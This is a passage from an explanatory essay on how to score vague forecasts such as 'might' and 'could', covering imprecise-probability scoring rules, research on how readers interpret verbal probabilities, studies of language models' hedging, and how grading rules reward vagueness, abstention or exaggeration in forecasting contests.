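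Someone who says "might" accepts only bets that can't lose, so they never accept a bad bet but pass up many good ones. The penalty for saying "might" therefore depends on how heavily the grader counts missed good bets. If the grader counts them as heavily as accepted bad bets, anyone with a single probability does best by reporting it. Konek also considers scores that count bad bets more heavily, which let speakers be more cautious.

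Konek wants some score in his family under which no other forecast does better than the honest range in every possible outcome, and under which every self-contradictory forecast can be improved on. He doesn't require the honest range to have the best expected score. This is a fairly weak guarantee, and Konek says the paper makes progress toward it without fully reaching it. The guarantee also lets the grader choose a different score for each range, which is of limited use to someone who has to announce one rule for everybody.

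### Tying the score to a decision

We can also judge a range by what happens to people who act on it. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, assume that the reader chooses the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case the range allows. The forecaster's score is the loss the reader then suffers.

Suppose the chance of rain varies from day to day between 10% and 40%. A walker assigns a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella and 4 to getting soaked. In the walker's worst case, a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the walker takes it. A farmer assigns a loss of 4 to watering the crop and 5 to a dry day without watering. In the farmer's worst case, a 90% chance of a dry day, not watering has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the farmer waters.

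A forecaster who serves only the walker could say "40%" and get the same score as for the honest range. But no single number would lead the walker to take the umbrella and the farmer to water, because the walker takes it only if the forecast is above 25% and the farmer waters only if it is below 20%.

Fröhlich and Williamson prove that this holds more generally. An honest range never does worse than another report in the worst case. For every decision, a single number can do as well as some ranges, but for any report that differs from the honest range, there is some decision in which the honest range does better. Ranges are therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecast, as is usually true of public warnings.

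Their mathematics mainly concerns ranges like the one in this example, where the probability itself varies from day to day. They leave open how to account for a forecaster's own ignorance as well. An official who says a cyberattack "could" happen is probably expressing ignorance, so the results may not apply directly to such warnings.

### Choosing a point in the range at random

Singh and colleagues start with a forecaster who doesn't know the exact probability and believes only that it lies between 20% and 40%. They argue that earlier attempts failed because this forecaster can't choose between two reports when one is better if the probability is 20% and the other is better if it is 40%. The reader can help by announcing beforehand how they will turn a range into a decision, perhaps by averaging or by preparing for the worst case. The forecaster can then use the same rule to choose a report,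 and receives a share of the reader's gains.

If the reader announces the method in advance, an honest range is a best answer, but other answers can do equally well. For example, if the reader is going to use the midpoint, a forecaster who believes 20–40% does just as well by reporting 30%. Singh and colleagues therefore have the reader announce only how likely each method is, then choose one at random after receiving the report. They prove that this can make the honest range the only best answer.

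For a yes-or-no event, the reader could draw a weight λ evenly between 0 and 1, calculate

m = λ × (low end) + (1 − λ) × (high end),

and give m an ordinary Brier score. If the forecaster applies the same weight to their own range of 20–40%, the reported m matches their belief for every possible draw only when they report 20–40%. Reporting a flat 30% adds about 0.003 to the expected score, and reporting 0–100% adds about 0.093. "Might" is then a much more expensive answer than a slightly overprecise one.

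This solution depends heavily on the forecaster letting the draw settle their own doubts as well. Averaged over all the draws, the score for a range is

(midpoint − y)² + width²/12.

For a range of 20–40%, this is 0.003 worse than the score for a flat 30%, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who cares only about the average score on a public leaderboard should therefore report 30%. The randomization avoids the impossibility theorem by changing how the forecaster evaluates the report, and it's unclear how many forecasters would think that way.

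A tournament could more simply ask for a range to publish and one number from inside it to score. Someone who thinks the probability is 20–40% may find it arbitrary to pick 30%, but 30% is at most 10 percentage points from any probability in the range, so the choice adds no more than 0.01 to the expected Brier score. For someone whose range is 0–100%, picking 50% can add as much as 0.25. Speakers who know a fair amount therefore lose very little by naming a number, but they can publish a wider or narrower range than the one they believe without changing their score.

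## What "might" and "could" tell a reader

Most people who write "might" or "could" will never give a number, so a grader who wants to score their warnings has to convert the words into probabilities. That works only if readers can infer a probability from such words. For decades, psychologists have studied whether they can, usually by asking people to write a percentage next to a phrase, but some of the best-known experiments tested "likely" and "unlikely" instead.

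### Experiments on "likely" and "unlikely"

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants wrote down the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the official ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

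Among people who saw only the words, 59% of the best estimates fell inside the official range. The link raised this to just 64%, partly because fewer than half the group clicked it. Brackets raised it to 82%. Best estimates had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". If a grader scores each reader separately, that disagreement alone adds about 0.02 to the Brier score for "likely" and 0.04 for "unlikely".

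The experiment extended work by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, in which readers of sentences from IPCC reports did much worse. In one of those studies, readers without the IPCC's table gave a best estimate inside the official range only 21% of the time. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were 44% and 54%, only ten points apart and both outside the IPCC's ranges.

Wintle's team didn't test "might", "could", "may" or "possible", and their results for "likely" can't be used for those words. Their best remedy, printing a numeric range after the word, won't work for "might" either, because ICD 203 gives no range for it. A writer who added their own range would already have given a probability, so the grader would have nothing to convert.

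### Numbers for "might" and "possible"

The CIA survey did test the words themselves, and its analysts most often answered 50%, though their agreement was fairly weak.

In Ruth Beyth-Marom's *How Probable Is Probable?* (1982), an early academic study, people translated phrases into numbers. Teigen (2022) reviews many such experiments in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* and finds that groups agree fairly well on average, but individuals differ more than most people realize. In some of the studies, people put "entirely possible" at around 50%. The review also cites "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" as too vague to be useful.

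*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews have found that a person tends to give a word the same meaning each time, although other studies dispute this. Such consistency would help a grader predict what one reader takes from "might", but it wouldn't produce a single number for a public warning with thousands of readers.

A percentage also leaves out part of what readers take from a phrase. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. When the description said there was "some possibility" that the treatment would help, nearly everyone advised her to try it. When it called the benefit "quite uncertain", only a third did. Yet people took both phrases to mean a 30–35% chance. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

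The difference seems to come from what each phrase makes people think about. When researchers ask why an outcome is "possible", almost everyone gives reasons to expect it, but when they ask why it is "uncertain", people give reasons not to expect it. This fits the philosophers' suggestion that "might" draws attention to a possibility. A grader who converts both of Marianne's phrases to 33% records the probability but not the advice each phrase conveyed.

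### "Could" for the most extreme outcome

Researchers can also show people a range of outcomes and ask which one a word fits. Teigen and Petra Filkuková introduced this method. Suppose a test of 100 batteries finds they last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People say a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5 hours, the longest time. In later experiments, people also chose high values for "may", "could" and "possible", even when as few as 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. For "likely", they chose a value near the middle.

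So people use "could" for outcomes at the edge of a range, but they give much higher numbers when asked directly what probability such words mean. This mismatch can worsen a writer's score. Suppose a writer uses "could" only for outcomes with a 10% chance. If readers take the word to mean 10%, the implied forecasts average 0.09 on the Brier score. If they take it to mean 50%, the average worsens to 0.25, although the writer's judgment is the same.

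The pattern persisted when researchers showed people a graph of the distribution or explained the terms in numbers. The 2005 sentence about how soon Iran "could" produce enough fissile material also fits the pattern, because it described the fastest imaginable schedule.

The battery experiments depend on a quantity that can be larger or smaller. A warning that temperatures "could" rise by 4 degrees has a range of projections behind it, and a grader should look for 4 degrees near the top of that range. A warning that war could break out has no such range, so the experiments are less help there. "Can last 3.5 hours" may also be a claim about what batteries are able to do.

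### When 50% means "no idea"

The 50% that people give for "might" may mean only that they don't know the probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no number in mind. In a later study with two colleagues, they asked adolescents and adults about various risks. People answered "50" more often when asked for the chance of harm to one person than when asked what percentage of a population would be harmed. The change of wording shouldn't matter much to someone with a real estimate, so some of those answers probably meant "I don't know".

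Readers who answer 50% because they have no number in mind distort the average. Suppose 80 of 100 readers take "might" to mean 10%, and the other 20 write 50% because nothing else comes to mind. The average is 18%, which none of them meant. We can't tell from the CIA survey how many of its 50% answers were given for this reason. A survey that offered "no particular number" as an answer would be more informative.

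Readers do agree on what an even chance is. Wintle and colleagues found that their participants' reading of "roughly even chance" matched the official range almost perfectly. But a grader who hears "fifty-fifty" doesn't know whether the speaker has weighed the evidence or has none.

### Severe outcomes and tactful speakers

Readers also interpret the same word differently depending on the outcome it describes. In 2006 Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop a condition. People took "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia.

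Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute this to tact. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news, and a patient who suspects this will revise the probability upward. According to Teigen, patients often recognize such understatements, but those who take the words literally can be misled.

People who issue public warnings can be under pressure to overstate the risk. An official who wants people to leave before a flood has a reason to use strong language, and a listener who knows this may discount it. So an official who says "It could be serious" may be exaggerating, while a doctor who says the same thing may be understating the risk.

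"Risk", the word that the signatories of the Bernanke letter later relied on, causes similar trouble. Teigen describes a health authority's recommendation to call any medical risk above 1% "high". Students and doctors surveyed by researchers put "high risk" at around 40–50% and "low risk" at 5–10%, so the recommendation would label even their low risks "high".

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies covering 145 phrases, separated mild from severe outcomes because its authors expected severity to change the answers. The numbers people gave for the phrases still varied widely, both between studies and within the same study. A conversion table for "might" would therefore need different entries for a headache and a war, and even those would be rough averages. People who read the whole document can allow for some of this, which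 may partly explain why the three readers in Lehner's study agreed reasonably well.

### Do language models' hedges carry information?

A language model's hedges are easier to test, because a grader can ask the model hundreds of questions and count how often its hedged answers are right, instead of guessing what the hedges mean.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They didn't ask the models to express confidence. Two of the researchers then coded the answers' wording as "hedged" (for example, "I think" or "might"), "assertive" ("definitely") or "qualified", which included "likely" and all plain statements.

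Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge did carry some information. But the models hedged only about 200 of their roughly 1,170 answers, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues measured how well the wording separated wrong answers from right ones by calculating the probability that a random wrong answer has less confident wording than a random right one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. In about two-thirds of such pairs, neither answer has a hedge.

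Even a perfect table for converting these hedges into probabilities would improve a grader's predictions only slightly. About 56% of all the answers were right, and a grader who gave every answer that chance of being right would get a Brier score of 0.247. A grader who knew the exact error rates for hedged and unhedged answers would get 0.239, which is about 3% better.

The results for questions with a missing detail are especially worrying. The models sensibly asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but their wrong answers contained hedges about as often as before (27% compared with 22%, which could be due to chance). A user who forgot to mention Geronimo would usually get no sign that the model had guessed which chief they meant.

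The coding was fairly rough. Because "likely" counted as "qualified", some of the "unhedged" answers contained weak hedges, and the results don't separate "might" from "I think". The coders' agreement on wording was only 0.498 at first, where 1 is perfect, and reached 1 after they reread the definitions and recoded the answers. Still, an earlier study with different methods points the same way. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between how assertive people thought a model's explanations were and an internal measure of the model's certainty.

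Hedges can be more informative if a system ties them to evidence. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built one for questions on which a model's own knowledge may conflict with the documents it has retrieved. The model first writes down what it knows as short notes, six times over. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The system then attaches "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly" to the note, and instructs the model to use matching words in its answer. Pham Van and Tran checked how often the model's statements of its own knowledge were right:

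| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5: share right (number of answers) | Llama 3.1: share right (number of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% (626) | 70.9% (1,025) |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% (120) | 51.2% (484) |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% (99) | 30.0% (237) |
| No hedge or confidence word | 58.7% (1,758) | 61.1% (712) |

The order is right for both models. "Possibly" meant about 30%, well below the 50% that CIA analysts most often gave it. The words also helped their reader, the model that wrote the final answer. When Pham Van and Tran labeled every note "I am confident", the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Llama.

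These hedges weren't spontaneous, so they don't contradict the results of Sadi's team. They show that the same kind of words can carry more information when they are based on a measurement. Even then, by the calculation used above, knowing the wording would improve the Brier score by only about 6% for either model. Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers.

### One number, a distribution or neither

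A grader can justify converting "might" or "could" to a single number if the speaker agreed to the number beforehand, as analysts do with the terms in ICD 203, or if the grader has a record of the same speaker's earlier claims. If 30% of the statements that Llama marked "possibly" were right, then 30% is a fair conversion for its next "possibly" on similar questions under the same instructions. The grader should use that figure to score only later claims, because scoring the claims it came from would make the speaker look perfectly calibrated whatever they had said.

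Without an agreement or a record, a distribution describes readers' interpretations of a sentence better than a single number does. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives each hedge a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average reading is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. To find the curves, the researchers used three small language models in place of human readers. Another model wrote each hedge into 20 sentences, based on statements such as "The medication is effective in treating the disease". Each of the three models rated every sentence three times, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge.

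The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's. The test favored the models, because their instructions included human ratings of various hedges from the same source. The instructions also told them to rate a sentence without hedges near 100%. If people also read unhedged sentences as nearly certain, they will trust models far too much, since the unhedged answers in the two studies above were right only about 60% of the time.

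As with separate readers' numbers, a grader can average the Brier score over such a distribution, so that a speaker gets a worse score for wording that readers interpret differently. If the average reading is 75% and the statement is false, the score is 0.571 when α + β is 20, and 0.625 when α + β is 2 and readers disagree more. The paper's own measure, Faithfulness Divergence, instead penalizes a false statement more heavily when readers agree on what it means. That is reasonable for measuring how much the truth will surprise an audience, but the paper says it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a grader used it as a score anyway, speakers could reduce the penalty for a mistake by choosing words that everyone understands differently.

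If a speaker had no probability in mind, a grader can't recover one from the distribution of numbers that readers assign to "might". If those numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the averaged Brier score would be 0.33 whether or not the event happened. The speaker would get a fixed penalty for vagueness, and the score wouldn't measure their foresight. In the Iran estimate, "might" meant that the analysts couldn't assign a probability, so a grader should record an abstention instead of converting the word to a number. A grader should do the same with a single "it cannot be ruled out" from someone with no track record and no published definition of the phrase.

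## What each rule gives a forecaster reason to say

Forecasters who know how a grader will treat "could" can choose their words accordingly. Suppose an analyst believes a coup has a 10% chance and is deciding whether to write "10%" or "a coup could happen". An analyst who cares only about the expected score, and not about whether a missed coup does more harm than a false alarm, can use a little algebra to work out which wording is better under each rule.

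Let p be the probability the analyst believes and q the number the grader enters. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the analyst expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The wording affects only (q − p)², so this term is the penalty for vagueness. It is zero if the grader enters the analyst's own belief, and largest when the analyst knew a lot but used a word that didn't convey it. If "could" counts as 50%, an analyst who thinks a coup is as likely as not loses nothing by writing it, while one who is sure there will be no coup loses 0.25.

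The table below gives the results for the analyst who believes 10%. The last column shows each option's expected gain over a reference forecast, b, of 5%, calculated as (b − p)² − (q − p)².

| What the analyst writes | Number the grader enters | Expected Brier score | Expected gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.0025 |
| "Could", read as 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.1575 |
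| "Could", read as "will" | 1 | 0.90 | −0.8075 |
| "Could", left out | None | None | 0 |

The honest forecast, "10%", has the best expected score, but only by a small margin. If there is no coup, which the analyst thinks is 90% likely, "10%" scores 0.01 and the reference scores 0.0025, so the analyst will usually score slightly worse than someone who quoted the base rate. It would take nearly 600 unrelated questions like this one, which could be a whole career's worth, for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

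The log score ranks the options in the same order, but the penalties differ. Reading a 10% belief as 50% lowers the analyst's expected score by 0.37. Reading it as "will" lowers it infinitely, because the analyst scores minus infinity if the coup doesn't happen. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) cites a result by Leonard Savage that singles out the Brier score's penalty. If swapping the belief and the stated probability must leave the penalty unchanged, so that believing 10% and saying 50% is penalized as much as believing 50% and saying 10%, then a proper rule for yes-or-no events must use some multiple of (q − p)² as its penalty.

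All this assumes that the analyst's belief is accurate. Usually nobody can check, because nobody knows the true probability of a coup. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds whose true probabilities the researchers know, so they can measure the squared error (q − p)² directly, with p as the true probability. On questions with mid-range probabilities, answering 50% every time gave an average squared error of 0.075, while 24 language models averaged 0.141. With a different weighting of the questions, the figures were 0.096 and 0.143. Selecting mid-range questions favors the constant answer, but the result is still a useful warning that "could", read as 50%, scores better than a number that is badly wrong.

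### Dropping the uncertain questions

The zero in the table's last row depends on comparing the analyst with a reference. If the grader instead drops "could" claims and publishes a plain average, the analyst can improve that average a lot by being vague. Suppose the analyst knows the exact probabilities of ten events, five at 5% and five at 50%. Giving numbers for all ten produces an expected average of about 0.149. If the analyst writes that the five 50% events "could" happen, and the grader drops them, the expected average falls to 0.0475, which makes the analyst look about three times as accurate without knowing anything more.

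Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants to protect an average score of 0.0475 should skip every event whose chance is between 5% and 95%, even when they know that chance exactly. A forecast of 30%, for example, scores at least 0.09, so it makes this forecaster's average worse whatever happens.

The Canadian intelligence analysts had a mean score of 0.074 after the researchers dropped the "could" claims. By the same calculation, an analyst determined to protect that average would give only forecasts below about 8% or above about 92%. The Canadians in fact gave many forecasts in between, such as 75%.

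### Giving silence a score

A grader can prevent this by fixing the list of questions beforehand and entering the reference forecast wherever the forecaster gives no number. The forecaster then can't expect to do better by keeping quiet, because an honest answer has an expected gain of (b − p)², which is never negative. In the ten-event example, if the reference is 30% for each of the five uncertain events, writing "could" forfeits an expected gain of 0.04 on each. If the reference is 50%, writing "could" forfeits nothing, which seems fair because the analyst's own forecast is also 50%.

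The grader also has to add up the gains, or divide them by the number of questions on the whole list. If the grader divides by the number of questions answered, forecasters again have a reason to skip some. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that the crowd puts at 5% and a forecaster knows will not happen. By the formula above, saying 0% gains only 0.0025. They observe that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so answering this one would lower a good forecaster's average, and the crowd's estimate would go uncorrected. Metaculus avoids this within a single question by counting the score as 0 for the time before someone makes a forecast, so anyone who expects to do better than 0 has a reason to answer early.

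Rewarding totals may also lead people to give numbers that contain no information of their own. Many platforms compare a forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's scores. Suppose two other people say 20% and 60%. A newcomer who knows nothing can copy their average, 40%, and will beat their average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. (The 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, which also appears when a grader scores several readers of a phrase separately.) Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average never does worse than leaving the question blank. One of them, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that someone who copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within months.

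The grader can stop this by comparing people with the crowd's combined forecast instead of its average score, so that copying the combined forecast earns exactly zero. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does something close to this. It takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts, each by a different person. The subtraction also adjusts for how hard the question was.

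Metaculus's older points system gave forecasters too little for not answering. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, many questions gave points even to a forecaster who turned out to be as wrong as possible, so anyone collecting points would answer them all. Everybody in the dispute over this system agreed that its scoring rule was proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by giving their honest probability. Adding 10 points to every answer wouldn't change that, so the grader has to decide separately how many points to give for no answer. That decision determines whether forecasters write "could" instead of giving a number.

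### Differences, ratios and square roots

The gains above are differences between the forecaster's score and the reference's, but people often prefer a percentage improvement, which is a ratio. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, the analyst believes the chance of a coup is 10%, and the reference forecast is 5%. If the grader divides the analyst's Brier score by the reference's score on that one question, the divisor is 0.0025 if there is no coup and 0.9025 if there is. Errors when there is no coup then count for so much more that the analyst does best by announcing about 0.03%, and would do far worse by announcing 10%. If the grader takes the ratio only once, after averaging over many independent questions, the incentive to understate the risk becomes negligible.

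The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, recently made a similar mistake. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a "Brier Index" and called it strictly proper, but an addendum of March 5, 2026 withdrew that claim. The index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average score). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives this formula for the version that adjusts for difficulty. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error into the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who believes 10% expects an index of 82 for saying 10% and 90 for saying 0%. As with the ratio, this matters much less over hundreds of questions, but a person who issues one public warning is judged on a single question.

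### Choosing one's own questions

A fixed list of questions works only if someone other than the forecaster chooses them. Columnists and institutes choose what to warn about, so they can pick easy questions. Scoring them against the base rate instead of a flat 50% removes most of the advantage of doing this, although an unusual event may not have an obvious base rate.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* suggests that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to ask questions that look harder than they are. A reader who sees only the firm's questions and score would have trouble noticing this.

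Even in organized tournaments, people usually choose which questions to answer. The Good Judgment Project told its volunteers to minimize their average Brier score over the events they chose to forecast, and they left about 66% of the possible forecasts blank. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) argue in *An IRT forecasting model* that people pick events that seem easy or that they know about, which makes them look more expert than they are. Their alternative to average Brier scores, borrowed from the statistics of school tests, estimates each forecaster's skill together with each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates good forecasters from bad ones. Skill estimates from the project's first three years predicted Brier scores in the fourth year better than the raw averages did.

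This is an improvement, but it can't fully correct for strategic silence. When Bo and colleagues fitted the model to 241 very active forecasters, they treated missing answers as missing at random, but the answers of someone who writes "could" whenever they are unsure are not missing at random. The model can allow for a question that everyone finds hard, but an analyst still benefits from skipping a question that is hard for them and easy for most people.

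ForecastBench has to make a similar adjustment, so it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection has a sound basis. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same set of situations.

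### Deciding what was meant after the outcome

Vagueness also carries no penalty if the speaker can choose what the claim meant after the outcome is known. Suppose a columnist says that "could" meant 80% if the event happened and 20% if it didn't. The Brier score is 0.04 either way, which is better than the 0.09 expected by an analyst who honestly wrote "10%", and the columnist needs no knowledge of the subject to get it. The signatories of the Bernanke letter could likewise choose what "risk" meant after the outcome was known.

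The columnist needn't be dishonest, since people tend to remember their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. If someone said 50% and the grader relies on a memory that has drifted 12.5 points toward the outcome, the score is 0.14 instead of 0.25. So a grader should write down the reading on the day of the claim.

Deadlines allow a less obvious version of the same trick, because a warning that something will happen by December can come true in March but can't fail until December. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired immediately. Otherwise, Alex has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Suppose the grader averages the score only over the time until the question is settled. The first week's forecast then makes up the entire score if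 Alex is fired this week, but only one fifty-second of it if not. A forecaster who announces 99% for the first week averages +68, compared with +36 for an honest forecaster. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and giving a score of zero for any time after an early outcome. The honest forecaster then averages +56 and the one who exaggerates averages +48.

Mistakes in recording whether the event happened also distort forecasts. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that the grader will record a "yes". If the grader is wrong 5% of the time at random, a forecaster who thinks a danger has a 1% chance of happening should say 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for the log score in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, showing that a forecaster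 gains by never going below a certain floor or above the matching ceiling. Loose outcome criteria therefore give even an honest forecaster a reason to be less definite about rare dangers.

### Prizes for coming first

Expected scores are a good guide to forecasters' behavior only if forecasters care about them. Many contests give a prize or a title to the best few, so forecasters care about their rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people forecasting one event, which Ann thinks is 80% likely and Ben thinks is 90% likely. If both are honest, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 20% likely by her estimate. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating makes her expected Brier score worse but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

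The temptation grows when many questions depend on one hidden fact. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, an unseen coin toss decides whether every flip in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before the series starts, an honest forecaster gives each flip a 50% chance of heads. One gambler says 67% for every flip, and another says 33%. Under the log score, where higher is better, the gambler who guessed right expects −0.64 per flip and the one who guessed wrong expects −0.87. The honest forecaster expects −0.69 in both cases. That is better than a gambler's average of −0.75, but over a long series one of the gamblers will almost certainly win. An election can link a year's political questions in the same way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate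 as possible.

Contests of this kind discourage vagueness, since a claim entered as 50% can't win if one rival says 40% and another says 60%. But they equally discourage forecasters who believe the probability is 50% from saying so. They also give people a reason to hide what they know, which is a problem because people who receive a warning usually need the reasoning as well as the number. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster said they had cut back on comments after realizing it was better not to share.

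Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of winning. With two people and one event, each starts with a 50% chance. The lottery then adds half the difference between their Brier scores to the more accurate person's chance and subtracts it from the other's. Ann then expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and 49.4% if she says 95%. This is nearly a coin toss. For many independent events, they suggest running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance that the best forecaster wins then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Organizers may still find it hard to explain to the runner-up why the prize depended on a random draw.

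### Paying for research

A proper rule rewards analysts for reporting what they believe, but an analyst who has done no research can honestly repeat the base rate. The analyst's incentive to do research depends on how much it would improve the score. Under the Brier score, the expected improvement is the average squared change in the analyst's probability, which is tiny for rare dangers. Suppose a month's work would move an analyst from 5% to either 1% or 9%, with equal chances. The expected improvement is 0.04², or 0.0016.

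Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about averages. On a set of 50 questions with a 5% base rate and 50 that are like coin tosses, a forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the others averages 0.125. Another forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other 50, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. A forecaster who wants a good average should therefore spend time on close elections rather than unlikely disasters, even if knowing about the disasters would be far more useful.

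Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) find in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that, if all scores must lie between 0 and 1, the proper rule that gives the strongest reason to do research is a bet at the reference forecast's odds. With a 5% reference, a forecaster who says "higher than 5%" gets 1 point if the event happens and 0 otherwise, while one who says "lower" gets 0.053 points if it doesn't happen and 0 otherwise. The two bets are equally good for someone who believes exactly 5%. Under this rule, a month's research is worth 0.021 points to the analyst above, about 13 times as much as under the Brier score.

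The drawback is that 6% and 60% earn the same score, because only the side of the reference matters. The Hamilton College students scored pundits in much the same way, except that their dividing line was always even odds. Li and colleagues point out that adding a very small amount of a strictly proper rule restores forecasters' reason to state the right number, while barely weakening the reward for research. The grader also has to know the reference in advance. If the grader doesn't know it, the Brier score does reasonably well, since its guaranteed reward for research is within a factor of 32 of the best that any single fixed rule can guarantee.

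Their results complicate the case for a fixed list. Suppose a forecaster studies ten questions, each with a 50% reference, and has a 10% chance of finding the answer to each. If the grader averages the ten scores, the research raises the expected score by 0.05. If the forecaster may pick one question to count after doing the research, the gain is about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance of finding at least one answer. Letting forecasters choose their own questions spoils comparisons between them, but it can be a good way to get someone to look for danger in ten places. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) extends this to people who decide how hard to work on each task. In that setting, either a capped sum of separate scores or an all-or-nothing mark for passing a threshold always comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule.

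### Experts who want to seem well informed

Most people who issue warnings have a reputation but no formal score. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that wanting to be known as accurate is generally not enough to keep them honest. In the paper's model, an expert cares only about the audience's opinion of their ability. The expert receives private evidence, whose quality depends on that ability, and makes a statement. The audience later sees what happened and revises its opinion.

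In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes and the evidence points to one of them. Suppose everybody gives a financial crash a 10% chance, and an expert's evidence is right 75% of the time. The evidence now points to a crash. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a crash rises to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 25%.

The danger has more than doubled, and the public would want to know. But the expert still thinks there will probably be no crash, and the audience will think better of an expert whose statement matched the outcome. So the expert says all is well. With evidence of this quality, experts can be expected to report honestly only if the prior chance of a crash is between 25% and 75%.

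When the evidence can also vary in strength, experts can't credibly report all of it. If the audience took every statement at face value, experts would shade their reports, typically toward what people already expected. A sensible audience knows this and ignores fine distinctions. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that, in a tractable version of the model, experts can credibly send at most two different messages. They can tell the audience which way the evidence points, but not how strongly. With two possible outcomes, they can't do even that if the prior chance is below one-third or above two-thirds, however good their reputation is.

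The prediction is discouraging for warnings, which are mostly about events that people consider unlikely. It also suggests that vagueness doesn't depend on a gullible audience, since the audience in the model reasons perfectly. A forecast can also be vague even when its wording sounds precise. If an expert said "62%" whenever the evidence leaned toward a crash, listeners would learn no more from the number than from "could".

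The exact limits depend on special assumptions. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another kind of evidence that allows three messages, and when the evidence is normally distributed, the expert can always convey the direction. Experts who know their own ability can also always convey something, but they are then tempted to exaggerate, because able people tend to hold more extreme views. The finding that some information is lost is much more robust than the figure of one-third.

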